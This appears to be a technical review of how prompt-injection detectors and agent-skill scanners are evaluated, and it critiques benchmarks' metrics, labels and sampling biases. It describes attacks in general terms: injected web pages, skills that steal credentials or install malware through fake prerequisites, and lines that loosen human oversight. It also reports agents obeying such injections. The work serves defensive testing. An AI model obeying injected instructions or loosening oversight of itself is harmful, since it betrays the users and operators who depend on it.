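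Pooled over all fifteen models, 74% is the share of followed injections that the models flagged, not the share of flagged injections that they followed. Their average recall on all injections in Markdown pages, the format in this comparison, works out at roughly 78%, so models flagged the injections they followed almost as often as injections in general. Pooling hides large differences between models. Llama 3.1 8B followed the injection without flagging it on 19% of pages, and probably accounts for a large share of such cases.

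Models with high recall could still follow injections. Sonnet 5 caught about 98% of the injections in Markdown, yet it both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages. GPT-5.5, with a recall of about 97%, did so on 2.0%, and GPT-6 Astra on 1.6%. A model that looks for injections when asked may not look for them while it is doing something else. The agents were also told to carry out every step without stopping for confirmation, which may have made them more compliant.

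If an operator had made each model screen the page in a separate call before acting on it, the models would have caught about 74% of the injections that they obeyed. The operator would also have had to accept each model's false alarms.

The judge counted an injection as "followed" even if the agent complied only partially, such as by adopting a tone that only the injection had requested. A separate test on 1,024 tasks counted an attack as successful only if it achieved its whole goal. In that test, the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 2.05% of tasks. Across seven target agents, the original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, while revised versions succeeded on 31% to 95%.

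### Which wild injections are missing

Every wild injection in the collection was on a page that the deployed classifier had flagged or that matched one of the 25 patterns. The collection therefore lacks injections that both filters missed, which are the ones an operator most needs to know about. The researchers don't discuss this gap, and their paper has no limitations section. Google and Khodayari et al. also relied on pattern searches, but both acknowledge that such searches are incomplete.

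The effect on recall could be large. Suppose the pages contained 1,000 injections and the filters found 600. If a new detector caught 97% of those 600 but only half of the 400 the filters missed, its recall would be 97% on the collection but 78% on all 1,000.

The vote adds another bias, particularly for GPT-5.5, which was both a voter and a model under test. If GPT-5.5 missed an injection in both of its votes, the page could stay only if the other two models found the injection every time. The vote therefore removed some of the wild injections that GPT-5.5 was likely to miss, which probably raised its measured recall.

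The researchers labelled 37,095 of the 38,675 injections, or 96%, as explicitly worded. Zhang and colleagues had found explicit attacks easier to detect than stealthy ones, with average balanced accuracy of about 85% versus 75%. The share of explicit injections may be high because real attackers mostly write them or because the filters mostly find them, and we can't tell which from the collection.

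The labels are also uncertain. About 40% of the injections in the earlier test set had indirect or stealthy wording. If the older injections had kept their labels, they alone would have given the new collection more than 2,000 such cases, but it has only 1,580 in total. The researchers must have applied the labels differently, so the 96% depends partly on which injections they counted as indirect or stealthy.

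Wild injections can differ greatly between collections. Fewer than one in ten here are in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, whereas most of those that Khodayari and colleagues found were. About 45% of the injections in their web archive were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page. None of the four formats in *BrowseSafe++* includes these headers. The browser agent also read emails and shared documents, which a public web archive mostly lacks.

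The format check probably widened the difference. An injection that has to appear in a screenshot can't stay hidden, so the researchers would have had to move it or drop the pair. Yet the final collection lists more than 2,000 injections in places such as invisible form fields and code comments, and the researchers don't explain how these passed. In the earlier test, models detected hidden injections more easily than ones blended into visible text. Moving a hidden injection into view may therefore make the test harder than real browsing, while the filters make it easier. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

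The mix of attacks also changed during the year. Attempts to change the model's role rose from 21% of the distinct wild injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 35% in the third quarter of 2026. Over 2026, the researchers recorded 133 new combinations of attack type, placement and goal, on top of 481 from 2025. Changes in the deployed filters and in what attackers did could both have contributed to the shift. Every wild injection has a date, so an evaluator could train a detector on earlier ones and measure its recall on later ones.

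## Checking that a scanner found the planted change

When a detector in *BrowseSafe++* flagged both an injected page and its clean copy, its yes-or-no answer didn't show whether it had noticed the injection. Some tools also report what they found and where. An evaluator who has kept an exact record of the planted text can compare it with that report. Researchers at the Politecnico di Torino did this in 2026 for scanners that check agent skills.

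### Skills and skill scanners

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and reference files that an agent loads when it needs to do a particular job, such as making a presentation. Anthropic created the format and published it as an open standard in December 2025. The main file, SKILL.md, has a name and a short description, then the instructions.

*Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents load a skill in stages. The agent sees only the skill's name and description until a task needs the skill, and then reads the full instructions. It follows them using whatever access to files, the command line and the network the user has allowed.

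Most users get skills from strangers, so an attacker can publish a malicious skill or tamper with a popular one. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that one family of malicious skills had reached 1.7 million downloads. The attackers had cloned existing skills and later added code that stole credentials.

Skill scanners check the whole package, usually before installation. Cisco's Skill Scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector both combine fixed rules for known dangerous patterns with an optional language model that reads the instructions.

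In an email or a table, an instruction to the agent is suspicious in itself. In a skill, nearly every line is an instruction, so a scanner has to find the bad ones among the good. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) adds that the same line can be good or bad depending on who installs the skill. One of its planted instructions tells the agent to copy each finished document to an outside server, which is theft in most companies but routine in one that keeps its backups there.

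### Credit for the wrong finding

If an evaluator plants a data theft in a skill and the scanner warns only that the skill doesn't list the tools it uses, a test that counts flagged skills would still record a detection. *AgentTrap* (2026) counts this way and reports that Cisco's fixed rules flagged 26 of 91 malicious skills and five of 50 benign ones. The rules may have flagged some of the 26 for something other than the attack, as they did with the five benign skills.

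The error can be large. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) tested scanners on single lines that loosen human oversight, such as by letting the agent proceed without approval. They labelled 400 lines from public skills and found that 61 loosened oversight. They counted a line as found if the scanner quoted it or reported a problem of at least medium severity there.

With the language model GPT-5.4 enabled, SkillSpector flagged 90% of the skills whose labelled line loosened oversight, but it found only 46% of those lines. It also flagged 79% of the skills whose line tightened oversight and 85% of those whose line did neither. Counting flagged skills instead of found lines would have almost doubled the measured recall.

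Most of these lines are conveniences, not attacks. SkillSpector's developers didn't design it to find them, so the 46% isn't its recall on injections. When Sanko and Tian asked GPT-5.4 directly about oversight, it found 61% of the lines, and 71% of its flags were correct.

A simple model shows where the extra credit comes from. Let $r$ be the share of planted changes that a scanner finds and $g$ the share of clean host skills that it would flag anyway. If the two are independent, the share of injected skills with at least one finding is

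$$r + (1-r)g.$$

A scanner that finds half of the planted changes and flags 35% of clean skills would get credit for 67.5% of the injected ones.

### Keeping an exact record

*SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that plants changes in skills, a scanner that looks for them, and a checker that compares the scanner's findings with the planted changes. The planting tool saves the exact text it adds. The scanner has access to neither this record nor the original skill, and must quote the passage behind each finding.

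Mecca and colleagues report two measures:

- The generic detection rate is the share of injected skills in which the scanner reports any problem at all.
- The injection detection rate is the share of planted changes that the scanner identifies.

Their test has 345 cases. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to generate 180 of them by planting nine types of threat, including data theft and exposed credentials, in each of 20 skills. The other 165 come from *Skill-Inject*, which Schmotz and colleagues built by hand to test whether agents obey malicious skills. In that test, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini carried out 68% of the most blatant injections and Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out 8.5%.

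To decide whether SkillSecurer's scanner has found a planted change, the checker first compares the planted text with each quoted passage, ignoring capitals, spacing and formatting. If the two texts have $a$ and $b$ characters, and $m$ characters match, their similarity is

$$\frac{2m}{a+b}.$$

The checker accepts a similarity of 0.8 or more as a match. Suppose the planted text has 100 characters. If the scanner quotes all of it along with 40 characters of the surrounding text, the similarity is 200/240, or 0.83, and the checker accepts it. If the scanner quotes only 60 characters of the planted text, the similarity is 120/160, or 0.75. A fixed cut-off alone would reject this quotation even though it clearly comes from the right place. The checker therefore passes cases below 0.8 to a language model, which reads the findings and the record and decides whether any finding concerns the planted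 change.

### Results for four scanners

Mecca and colleagues compared their scanner with scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and Tencent (AI-Infra-Guard). They first ran the Cisco and NVIDIA scanners with rules alone, then ran all four with the same language model, Claude Sonnet 5. They later repeated the second comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the table, "any" is the generic detection rate and "planted" is the injection detection rate. A range means it was unclear whether some findings referred to the planted change.

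| Scanner | Language model | Generated, any | Generated, planted | Skill-Inject, any | Skill-Inject, planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | None | 7.2% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | None | 40.6% | 25.0–26.1% | 80.0% | 29.7–31.5% |
| SkillSecurer | Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Sonnet 5 | 95.6% | 93.9% | 100% | 78.8–79.4% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | Sonnet 5 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
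| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 53.9–93.9% | 95.8% | 47.3–85.5% |
| SkillSecurer | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.9% | 91.7% | 98.2% | 97.0% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.0% | 78.3–80.6% | 91.5% | 81.2–86.7% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.0% | 75.0% | 93.9% | 91.5–92.1% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.3% | 51.7–68.9% | 76.4% | 40.6–60.6% |

With Sonnet 5, the scanners' generic rates over all 345 cases range only from 96% to 100%. The injection detection rate is 100% for SkillSecurer, 99% for SkillSpector, 87% for Cisco's scanner and somewhere between 51% and 90% for AI-Infra-Guard.

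Cisco's scanner flagged every *Skill-Inject* file but missed the injection in at least 34 of the 165. Many of its reports were about problems with the package as a whole, such as a missing list of tools or an overly broad description.

SkillSpector's rules, which don't use a language model, have the same problem. They flagged 132 of the *Skill-Inject* files but missed the injection in at least 80 of them. Their generic rate was twice as high on *Skill-Inject* as on the generated cases, although they found only slightly more of the planted changes. Under the simple model above, the rules would flag about 71% of the clean *Skill-Inject* hosts and 20% of the clean hosts in the generated set.

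Mecca and colleagues could have measured those two shares by running the other scanners on the clean hosts, but they don't report doing so. Schmotz and colleagues asked seven language models whether they would recommend each skill, in both clean and injected versions. Claude Opus 4.5 advised against 2.9% of the clean skills and 95.6% of the injected ones, so flaws in the hosts can't explain much of the 95.6%. A clean copy gives some of the protection of an exact record, but it doesn't show which line the model objected to.

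Cisco's scanner with Sonnet 5 missed 11 of the 180 generated changes, eight of them because the scan failed to run. Ten of the 11 misses involved exposed credentials or indirect injections, and Mecca and colleagues attribute such gaps to scanners' reliance on specialised checks. But at least seven of those ten were failed scans, so they are not evidence of how well the checks work.

The results also don't support their suggestion that the generated cases are harder than *Skill-Inject*. With Sonnet 5, the other three scanners all found a smaller share of the *Skill-Inject* injections than of the generated ones.

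A scanner that quoted every line of a skill would have an injection detection rate of 100%. SkillSecurer didn't benefit from this loophole, since it reported 198 problems in the 180 generated cases, or about one per skill. SkillSpector reported 757, but it often gave several labels to the same passage, so its count overstates how much of each file it flagged.

### How reliable the matching was

The other scanners don't report their findings in SkillSecurer's format, so Mecca and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare each finding with the record of the planted change. It classed each finding as a confirmed match, a plausible match, no match or too vague to judge. The lower end of each range in the table counts only confirmed matches, and the upper end also counts plausible ones.

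Reviewers then checked 64 cases by hand, eight for each scanner on each of the two sets. They agreed with the automatic verdict in 52 of them (81%). Agreement over all cases was probably higher, because the sample gave extra weight to uncertain verdicts.

Ten of the disagreements concerned AI-Infra-Guard, which accounted for only 16 of the 64 cases. Its reports tend to use general labels such as "data exfiltration" or cover several issues at once, and both the model and the reviewers had trouble connecting them to a particular change. AI-Infra-Guard's true rate could lie outside the published range. The other two disagreements concerned Cisco's scanner. In one, the reviewers found a match that the model had missed, and in the other, they rejected a match that the model had labeled plausible.

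The matching looks reliable enough for the remaining scanners, but it may favor SkillSecurer. Only SkillSecurer proposes a repair for each problem, and the model that judged its findings also saw those repairs. If a repair deletes the planted text, the judge might match a vaguely worded finding to that text because of the repair.

AI-Infra-Guard's low score also reflects a choice about what to measure. A vague but correct warning might be enough for a user who only wants to know whether to install a skill, but a developer who has to fix the skill needs to know which line to change.

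### How much a perfect score proves

If a scanner misses a share $m$ of planted changes, the chance that it finds all of 345 independent ones is $(1-m)^{345}$. This chance falls to 5% when $m$ is about 0.9%, so finding all 345 would put the miss rate below that level with 95% confidence.

But the 345 cases aren't independent. The 180 generated cases share 20 host skills and one generator. By Mecca and colleagues' count, the 165 *Skill-Inject* cases come from 68 injections in 33 skills. (Schmotz and colleagues list 23 skills, and the later paper doesn't explain the difference.) If a scanner always found either all the changes in a skill or none of them, there would be only 53 independent results, and the limit would rise to about 5.5%. The correct limit is probably between these two values, because the type of injection matters as well as the skill.

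Those limits also apply only to changes like the ones in the test. Mecca and colleagues built both the planting tool and the winning scanner, so both may reflect the same assumptions about what an attack looks like. As one precaution, they did not let Sonnet 5 write the changes it would later have to find.

The *Skill-Inject* cases come from another group and are a better check, but Mecca and colleagues had already used them to choose the scanner's language model. They tried eight models on the same 165 cases and picked Sonnet 5 because it found every injection. The choice can't have raised the score by much, since Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each missed only one. They also tried Claude Fable 5, but its safeguards stopped every scan.

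SkillSecurer's lead over SkillSpector with Sonnet 5 comes from three cases out of 345. If the two scanners were equally good, SkillSecurer would do better on all three about one time in eight. An operator choosing between them might care more about the price. SkillSpector used about $48 of model time on the 345 cases, and SkillSecurer used about $28.

SkillSecurer's lead was larger with DeepSeek V4 Pro: it found 325 changes, while SkillSpector found 286 or 287. But in the generated half of that comparison, DeepSeek was used to detect changes it had also written, an overlap that Mecca and colleagues had wanted to avoid with Sonnet. On *Skill-Inject* alone, SkillSecurer found 160 injections and SkillSpector found 151 or 152. This suggests that SkillSecurer's design helps when the language model is weaker, but that the combined figures overstate the benefit.

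A perfect score also doesn't show that a scanner can identify legitimate instructions. In 92 of the 165 *Skill-Inject* cases, the label depends on the company's rules, as with the copies sent to an outside server. SkillSecurer gets credit for flagging all 92, but a company that had authorised those actions would count the same flags as false alarms. Schmotz and colleagues tested this by giving their screening models a policy that explicitly allowed the planted action. Claude Opus 4.5 still advised against every skill, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini recommended 68% of them.

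### Flaws that were already there

Mecca and colleagues took their host skills from SkillTrustBench, a public collection for testing scanners. They first ran their own scanner on 130 skills that the collection labels as normal. It flagged 45 (35%) and reported 87 problems. Three reviewers examined each problem, and a majority confirmed 74. None of the skills looked malicious, but many had weaknesses that an attacker might exploit, such as excessive access or unsafe ways of running code.

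Mecca and colleagues count a warning about an existing flaw or a skill's configuration as neither a detection of the planted change nor a false alarm, unless reviewers reject it. This avoids penalising a scanner for noticing real problems. An ordinary false-positive rate would count all 45 flagged skills as errors, even though most of the warnings were correct. However, the method requires people to check the warnings.

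Mecca and colleagues unfairly compare the 15% of SkillSecurer's warnings that reviewers rejected with published false-positive rates of 42% for SkillSpector and 84% for Cisco's scanner. Those rates are shares of harmless skills flagged, and the equivalent figure for SkillSecurer is 35%. With 130 skills, the 95% Wilson interval for that figure is about 27% to 43%, so SkillSecurer may not flag fewer harmless skills than SkillSpector.

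For the generated cases, they chose 20 hosts at random from the 85 skills in which their scanner, SkillSecurer, had found nothing. This keeps existing flaws from inflating SkillSecurer's generic rate, but it also guarantees a false-positive rate of zero on those hosts. It may also have made the test easier, because the planted change was usually the only thing in the file for SkillSecurer to report.

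Existing flaws are common in widely used skills as well. SkillSecurer flagged 168 of 954 popular skills from the skills.sh catalogue, and reviewers confirmed 84 of the 100 warnings they checked. To see whether such flaws matter in practice, Mecca and colleagues attacked five of the flagged skills in a sealed test environment, using agents running on six models. The attacks worked in 13 of the 30 runs. One skill was vulnerable with five of the models and another with none, and the agent on Sonnet 5 resisted all five attacks.

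## Generated and real malicious skills compared

None of the changes in Mecca and colleagues' 345 cases came from a real attack. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on generated and real malicious skills. Its collection, published in June, has 4,000 harmless skills and 3,944 malicious ones. Of the malicious ones, 3,214 were generated, 703 were found in the wild and 27 came from the test suites of existing scanners.

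### Making the skills and running them

Guo and colleagues sorted attacks by where they operate (in code, in written instructions or split between the two), by what they do, such as stealing data or changing the agent's role, and by how they are inserted into the skill. This gave 108 combinations. For each one, their tool looked up examples in a library of 3,026 malicious Python packages and 20,961 injection and jailbreak prompts. It gave the examples, along with a popular harmless skill as a template, to a version of the language model Qwen3.5-35B altered so that it would not refuse. Each generated skill kept the template's name, description and section structure.

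They then ran each candidate in a sealed environment. A coding agent received an ordinary request that matched the skill's advertised purpose, while monitoring software recorded the files, programs and network connections involved. A candidate passed if the record contained a sign of the attack that the tool had specified in advance, such as a connection to a particular address, or if GPT-5.4-mini judged with at least 0.7 confidence that the expected behaviour had occurred. The generating model could rewrite a failed candidate up to three times.

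Of 3,757 candidate skills, 3,214 passed. The pass rate was 94.5% for attacks in code and 75.8% for prompt injections. For prompt injections hidden in comments or invisible characters, it was 62.5%. Two reviewers examined 300 of the skills that passed and agreed with every label, although they could see the evidence from the run.

Running a skill gives good evidence that an attack in its code works. It gives weaker evidence that a prompt injection works, because Guo and colleagues also passed a candidate if the agent noticed the injection and refused to obey. A refusal confirms that the skill contains an injection, but not that the injection works. Passing these candidates also keeps injections that a model has already recognised, which may make the test easier for scanners that use models. Guo and colleagues don't report how many candidates passed this way.

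To collect the wild skills, the researchers started from public reports of malicious skills. They looked for the skills named in those reports and for others by the same accounts or on similar topics, and recovered deleted ones from version histories. Two researchers confirmed each skill by reading its code and instructions.

The wild sample is narrow. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 wild skills, and 607 of the skills tell the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite that is actually malware. Only 12 try to change the agent's goals, role or instructions. Guo and colleagues conclude that prompt injection is nearly absent from the wild sample, but that conclusion depends partly on how they label attacks. They use one fake prerequisite as an example of prompt injection, yet classify most of the wild skills as attacks in code.

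### Recall on wild skills and on the rest

Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner configurations, including VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus engines, and scanners from the software companies Snyk and Sentry. The table shows seven of them. The last column, calculated from the published counts, covers the generated skills plus the 27 from test suites. Where the published figures don't give an exact recall, the table shows a range or "about".

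| Scanner | Recall, all | Precision | FPR | Recall, wild | Recall, not wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a model | 98.4% | 80.5% | 23.4% | 92–96% | about 99% |
| Cisco, with a model | 92.7% | 71.4% | 36.6% | 98.2% | 91.5% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 84.6% | 15.5% | 74.0% | 89.4% |
| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 78.5% | 9.6% | 15–23% | about 39% |
| Sentry, rules only | 28.7% | 67.3% | 13.7% | 8–16% | about 32% |
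| Snyk | 28.7% | 93.2% | 2.1% | 77.2% | 18.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.1% | 87.9% | 7.2% |

Half of the skills in the test are malicious, and Cisco's scanner with a model has a precision of 71.4%. Guo and colleagues cite a count by Snyk that found 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills (1.9%) on ClawHub, a large skill marketplace. If the test had that share of malicious skills, the scanner's precision would be about 5%.

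VirusTotal has the lowest recall in the table on the full collection but one of the highest on the wild skills. If we rank the table's seven configurations by recall, eight or nine of the 21 pairs swap order between the wild skills and the rest of the collection, and seven of those swaps involve VirusTotal or Snyk. Sentry's and Cisco's scanners with models do well on both sets. For these seven configurations, Guo and colleagues overstate the change when they write that wild-only and full-benchmark evaluation rank detectors "almost oppositely".

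Guo and colleagues' breakdown by type of attack shows that Sentry's scanner with a model caught at least 648 of the 703 wild skills (92%), more than VirusTotal. Yet they name Cisco's scanner with a model and VirusTotal as the leaders on these skills.

### Why VirusTotal and Snyk did better on wild skills

Guo and colleagues attribute the change to the mix of attacks. About 87% of the wild skills deliver malware, usually through a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal recognises known malicious files and download chains, and Snyk inspects the software that a skill asks the user to install. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the wild skills that deliver malware, but only 16.7% of the 18 that steal data and 9.1% of the 33 that steal credentials.

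The type of attack can't be the whole explanation, because the collection also has 220 generated skills that deliver malware. VirusTotal's recall on this type was 73.3% overall. It caught nearly all of the 609 wild ones, so it could have caught at most about a tenth of the generated ones. The wild skills must contain something the generated ones lack, most likely files, links or package names that antivirus companies already knew. *AgentTrap* reports a similar result with malicious skills written for a test. VirusTotal flagged none of the 91, while a prompted language model flagged 80.

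Existing tools may also have found some of the known wild skills in the first place. Guo and colleagues began with reports by security companies, and Snyk publishes such reports. If Snyk's scanner found some of the skills, its measured recall on them will be too high. Antivirus companies could also have added the reported files to their databases before Guo and colleagues ran the test. VirusTotal's 87.9% would then measure its recall on attacks that had already been reported, which could be much higher than its recall on the day they appeared.

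Guo and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and their data can't separate it from their own explanation. Scans from before the reports would help distinguish the two. Web injections found by searching for known phrases have a similar problem, but here it would favour particular scanners. This possibility doesn't explain why AI-Infra-Guard did worse on the wild skills. Guo and colleagues suggest that many of those skills are so short that its language model has little to analyse.

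Other wild collections have similar origins. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) describes one built by researchers who first chose candidates with static analysis, which examines code without running it, then ran the candidates and reviewed them by hand. Any malicious skill that the static analysis missed was therefore left out.

Different wild collections can also contain the same skills. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared public datasets and found that 90 of the 124 wild malicious skills in one of them also appeared in MalSkillBench. Good results on both datasets would therefore be much weaker evidence than good results on two independent samples.

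Generated skills may also be too easy for some scanners. Cisco's scanner and AI-Infra-Guard both used GPT-5.4-mini, the same model that helped decide which generated skills to keep. The overlap is indirect because the model judged the agent's behaviour during selection, whereas the scanners use it to read the skills. But the selection process could still favour attacks that GPT-5.4-mini understands.

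Another concern is that generated skills can contain traces of how they were made. Wang and colleagues searched for phrases left over from construction, such as lines marking where an original skill began and ended. Of MalSkillBench's 3,426 distinct malicious skills, 904 contained at least one such phrase. A scanner with fixed rules probably wouldn't look for these phrases, but a classifier trained on the collection could learn them. MalSkillBench has no clean copies of the generated skills to test for this. Its harmless skills are the most downloaded ones on ClawHub, while the templates for the generated skills came from another marketplace.

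The choice of harmless skills probably helps VirusTotal too. All 4,000 had passed ClawHub's security screening. *ClawHub Security Signals*, a release of the marketplace's automated verdicts, includes results from VirusTotal. If the screening removed skills that VirusTotal flagged, VirusTotal's false-positive rate of 0.1% partly reflects how Guo and colleagues chose the harmless set.

### Attacks planted in real skills

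Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, made 199 malicious skills by inserting payloads at different positions in real, harmless ones. They wrote another 50 from scratch and added 17 for particular kinds of attack, such as social engineering. The 2,000 harmless skills came from a collection of 138,133 public ones.

The scanner looks for suspicious code patterns, unusual data and mismatches between a skill's description and its behavior. It caught 62.4% of the malicious skills with a precision of 63.4%, which works out to a false-positive rate of about 5%. Recall was 93% for data theft but zero for attacks that destroy files on the user's computer, because those attacks use the same commands as legitimate clean-up scripts.

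The scanner caught five of the 12 prompt injections (42%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 19% to 68%). Chen and colleagues explain that these five also contained blocks of code, which raised their scores. So the scanner seems to have detected the code rather than the instructions, and its recall on injections written only in ordinary language could be close to zero.

Chen and colleagues say that planted attacks can't fully reproduce how thoroughly a determined attacker would disguise a payload or fit it to its surroundings, so they treat their test as a lower bound on how difficult detection is. If they are right, 62.4% is too high for sophisticated attacks. It could still be too low for crude ones, because the researchers deliberately made a third of the samples difficult.

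To test the scanner on real skills, Chen and colleagues ran it on all 138,133 public ones. It flagged 2,414, or 1.75%, and the highest-scoring skills, which they examined by hand, were mostly legitimate security tools. This gives some evidence about false alarms but almost none about recall, because they did not look for malicious skills among the low scores. They also scanned only each skill's main file, although they expect most malicious code to be in the accompanying scripts.

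### "Real-world" cases that are mostly injected

SkillTrustBench, from which Mecca and colleagues took their host skills, is much larger. Tencent Zhuque Lab (2026) released it with a research group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) say in *Securing the AI Agent* that it distils 5,520 cases from 62,652 marketplace skills, and describe the cases as "real-world artifacts".

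That description fits the hosts better than the attacks. Wang and colleagues recorded the origins of malicious skills in public datasets. Subtracting the other datasets from their totals leaves 2,863 malicious skills from SkillTrustBench, of which 2,619 are attacks inserted into existing skills, 205 are synthetic and only 39 were found in the wild. SkillTrustBench is therefore closer to SkillsMetric's planted test than to a sample of what attackers publish.

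Yang and colleagues used it to test their own scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, with nine language models. Recall ranged from 94.9% to 99.7%, and the false-positive rate from 1.2% to 18.7%. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest false-positive rate, with 96.4% recall. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest recall and flagged 6.6% of the harmless skills.

These figures come from a subset of 556 cases. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard* lists 285 of them as malicious, 105 as suspicious and 166 as normal. The published percentages match these counts only if suspicious skills count as positives, so the recall figures cover both malicious and suspicious skills. The leaderboard also gives DeepSeek v4 Flash the same scores that Yang and colleagues report for Claude Opus 4.6, so at least one of the two sources probably names the wrong model.

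AI-Infra-Guard's recall in MalSkillBench was lower, at 86.6% overall and 74.0% on the wild skills. Guo and colleagues used a different language model, which may account for some of the difference. But Tencent developed both AI-Infra-Guard and SkillTrustBench, and it revises the scanner's prompts and rules using mistakes it has collected from the scanner. If those mistakes include SkillTrustBench cases, the scanner's scores on that benchmark will be higher than on unfamiliar skills.

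### Thirteen sources merged

Wang and colleagues combined 13 collections, including MalSkillBench and SkillTrustBench, to try to avoid the limits of any single one. Eleven of the collections together supplied 8,414 malicious skills. After removing duplicates, Wang and colleagues had 7,539, and they then dropped 34 whose text also appeared with a harmless label. The final set has 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills.

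In one of the conflicts, four AgentTrap cases used the same skill, but AgentTrap labelled two malicious and two harmless. Wang and colleagues suggest that the labels may describe the surrounding task, which isn't visible to a scanner that reads only the skill. Dropping such cases makes the labels more reliable but also removes some ambiguous examples, as happened in Rai's test of a context-aware detector.

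The merged collection was not mostly wild. Wang and colleagues classed only 413 of the original 8,414 malicious skills as wild. They left MalSkillBench's 3,944 skills unclassified because they found no reliable record of which were wild. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) later used an inventory in MalSkillBench's release to separate its wild and synthetic skills.

Wang and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on counts of words and word pairs. On a random split, it caught 96.5% of the malicious skills and flagged 9.4% of the harmless ones. When they held out three whole sources for testing, it still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. Fomin found a similar weakness in detectors trained on several datasets, but in that study both recall and false alarms got worse.

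The steady recall means little because the classifier also flags most unfamiliar harmless skills. Four-fifths of the training skills were malicious, which probably contributed to this. Training and testing on equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills lowered the false-positive rate on the held-out sources to 43.3%, which is still far too high for practical use.

The three held-out sources also differ greatly from one another. One supplied 728 of the 839 malicious test skills and no harmless ones, while another supplied 455 of the 545 harmless skills and only 21 malicious ones. Recall is therefore measured mainly on one source and false alarms mainly on another. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate the effect of an unfamiliar source from those of writing style, labelling and attack type. They use "comprehensive" to mean that the collection combines many sources,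 and they warn against treating its mix of attacks as representative of attacks elsewhere.

Off-the-shelf scanners did no better on the held-out sources. Cisco's rules caught 2.5% of the malicious skills and SkillSpector's rules caught none, and both had false-positive rates of about 1% or less. SkillFortify caught 25.3% but also flagged 49.9% of the harmless skills. All three scanned only the main instruction file and ran without a language model, so these results don't show how well they would do on complete skills.

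The choice of which alerts count as flags can change recall as much as the origin of the skills. Wang and colleagues counted only high-severity findings, and Cisco's rules caught 6.4% of the malicious skills in the whole merged collection, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert and reported 91% recall on 80 malicious skills, with a false-positive rate of 55%. Given how they built their dataset, they would expect half of those 80 skills to come from MalSkillBench. The tests also used different skills and files, so the threshold doesn't explain the whole gap.

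### Which samples are the better guide

Wild skills have the advantage that somebody actually published them. If two accounts published most of the malicious skills on a marketplace, a scanner that detects their skills will protect many users, even if it misses nearly everything else. An operator who needs protection from campaigns that are already public might reasonably choose VirusTotal, which caught 87.9% of the wild skills with very few false alarms. The operator would have rejected VirusTotal after testing it only on generated skills.

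Generated skills are useful because they include attacks that are rare now or that nobody has reported. Their labels don't depend on an existing tool having detected the attack, and antivirus companies are unlikely to have seen their files. But the evaluator chooses the mix of attacks. MalSkillBench has roughly equal numbers of skills for many of its 108 combinations, and there is no reason to think that attackers divide their efforts so evenly.

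The overall recall in MalSkillBench depends on another such choice, the proportion of wild skills. If $w$ is that proportion, $R_w$ is recall on wild skills and $R_g$ is recall on the rest, overall recall is

$$R = wR_w + (1-w)R_g.$$

Wild skills make up 17.8% of the malicious skills, and with that mix VirusTotal's overall recall is 21.6%. If they made up half, its recall would be about 48%. Its recall would exceed AI-Infra-Guard's only if they made up more than about 86%. Separate recall figures for wild and generated skills are more useful than these overall figures, because operators can weight them by the attacks they expect.

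The wild sample contains only 12 prompt injections aimed at the agent itself, too few to estimate recall precisely. Even if a scanner caught all 12, the lower bound of its 95% Wilson interval would be 76%. The 1,300 generated injections are enough to show differences between the scanners. Sentry's scanner with a model caught 97.6%, Cisco's with a model caught 83.1% and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard caught 74.8%. Cisco's and Tencent's scanners each caught only about a third of the injections that insert biased or false content into the agent's answers.

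The two scanners missed hundreds of injections that the agent had either obeyed or recognised, which is good evidence that the scanners have a weakness. The results are weaker evidence of what share of real injections they would miss. Mutants, the artificial faults used in mutation testing, have the same limit when they stand in for real software faults.
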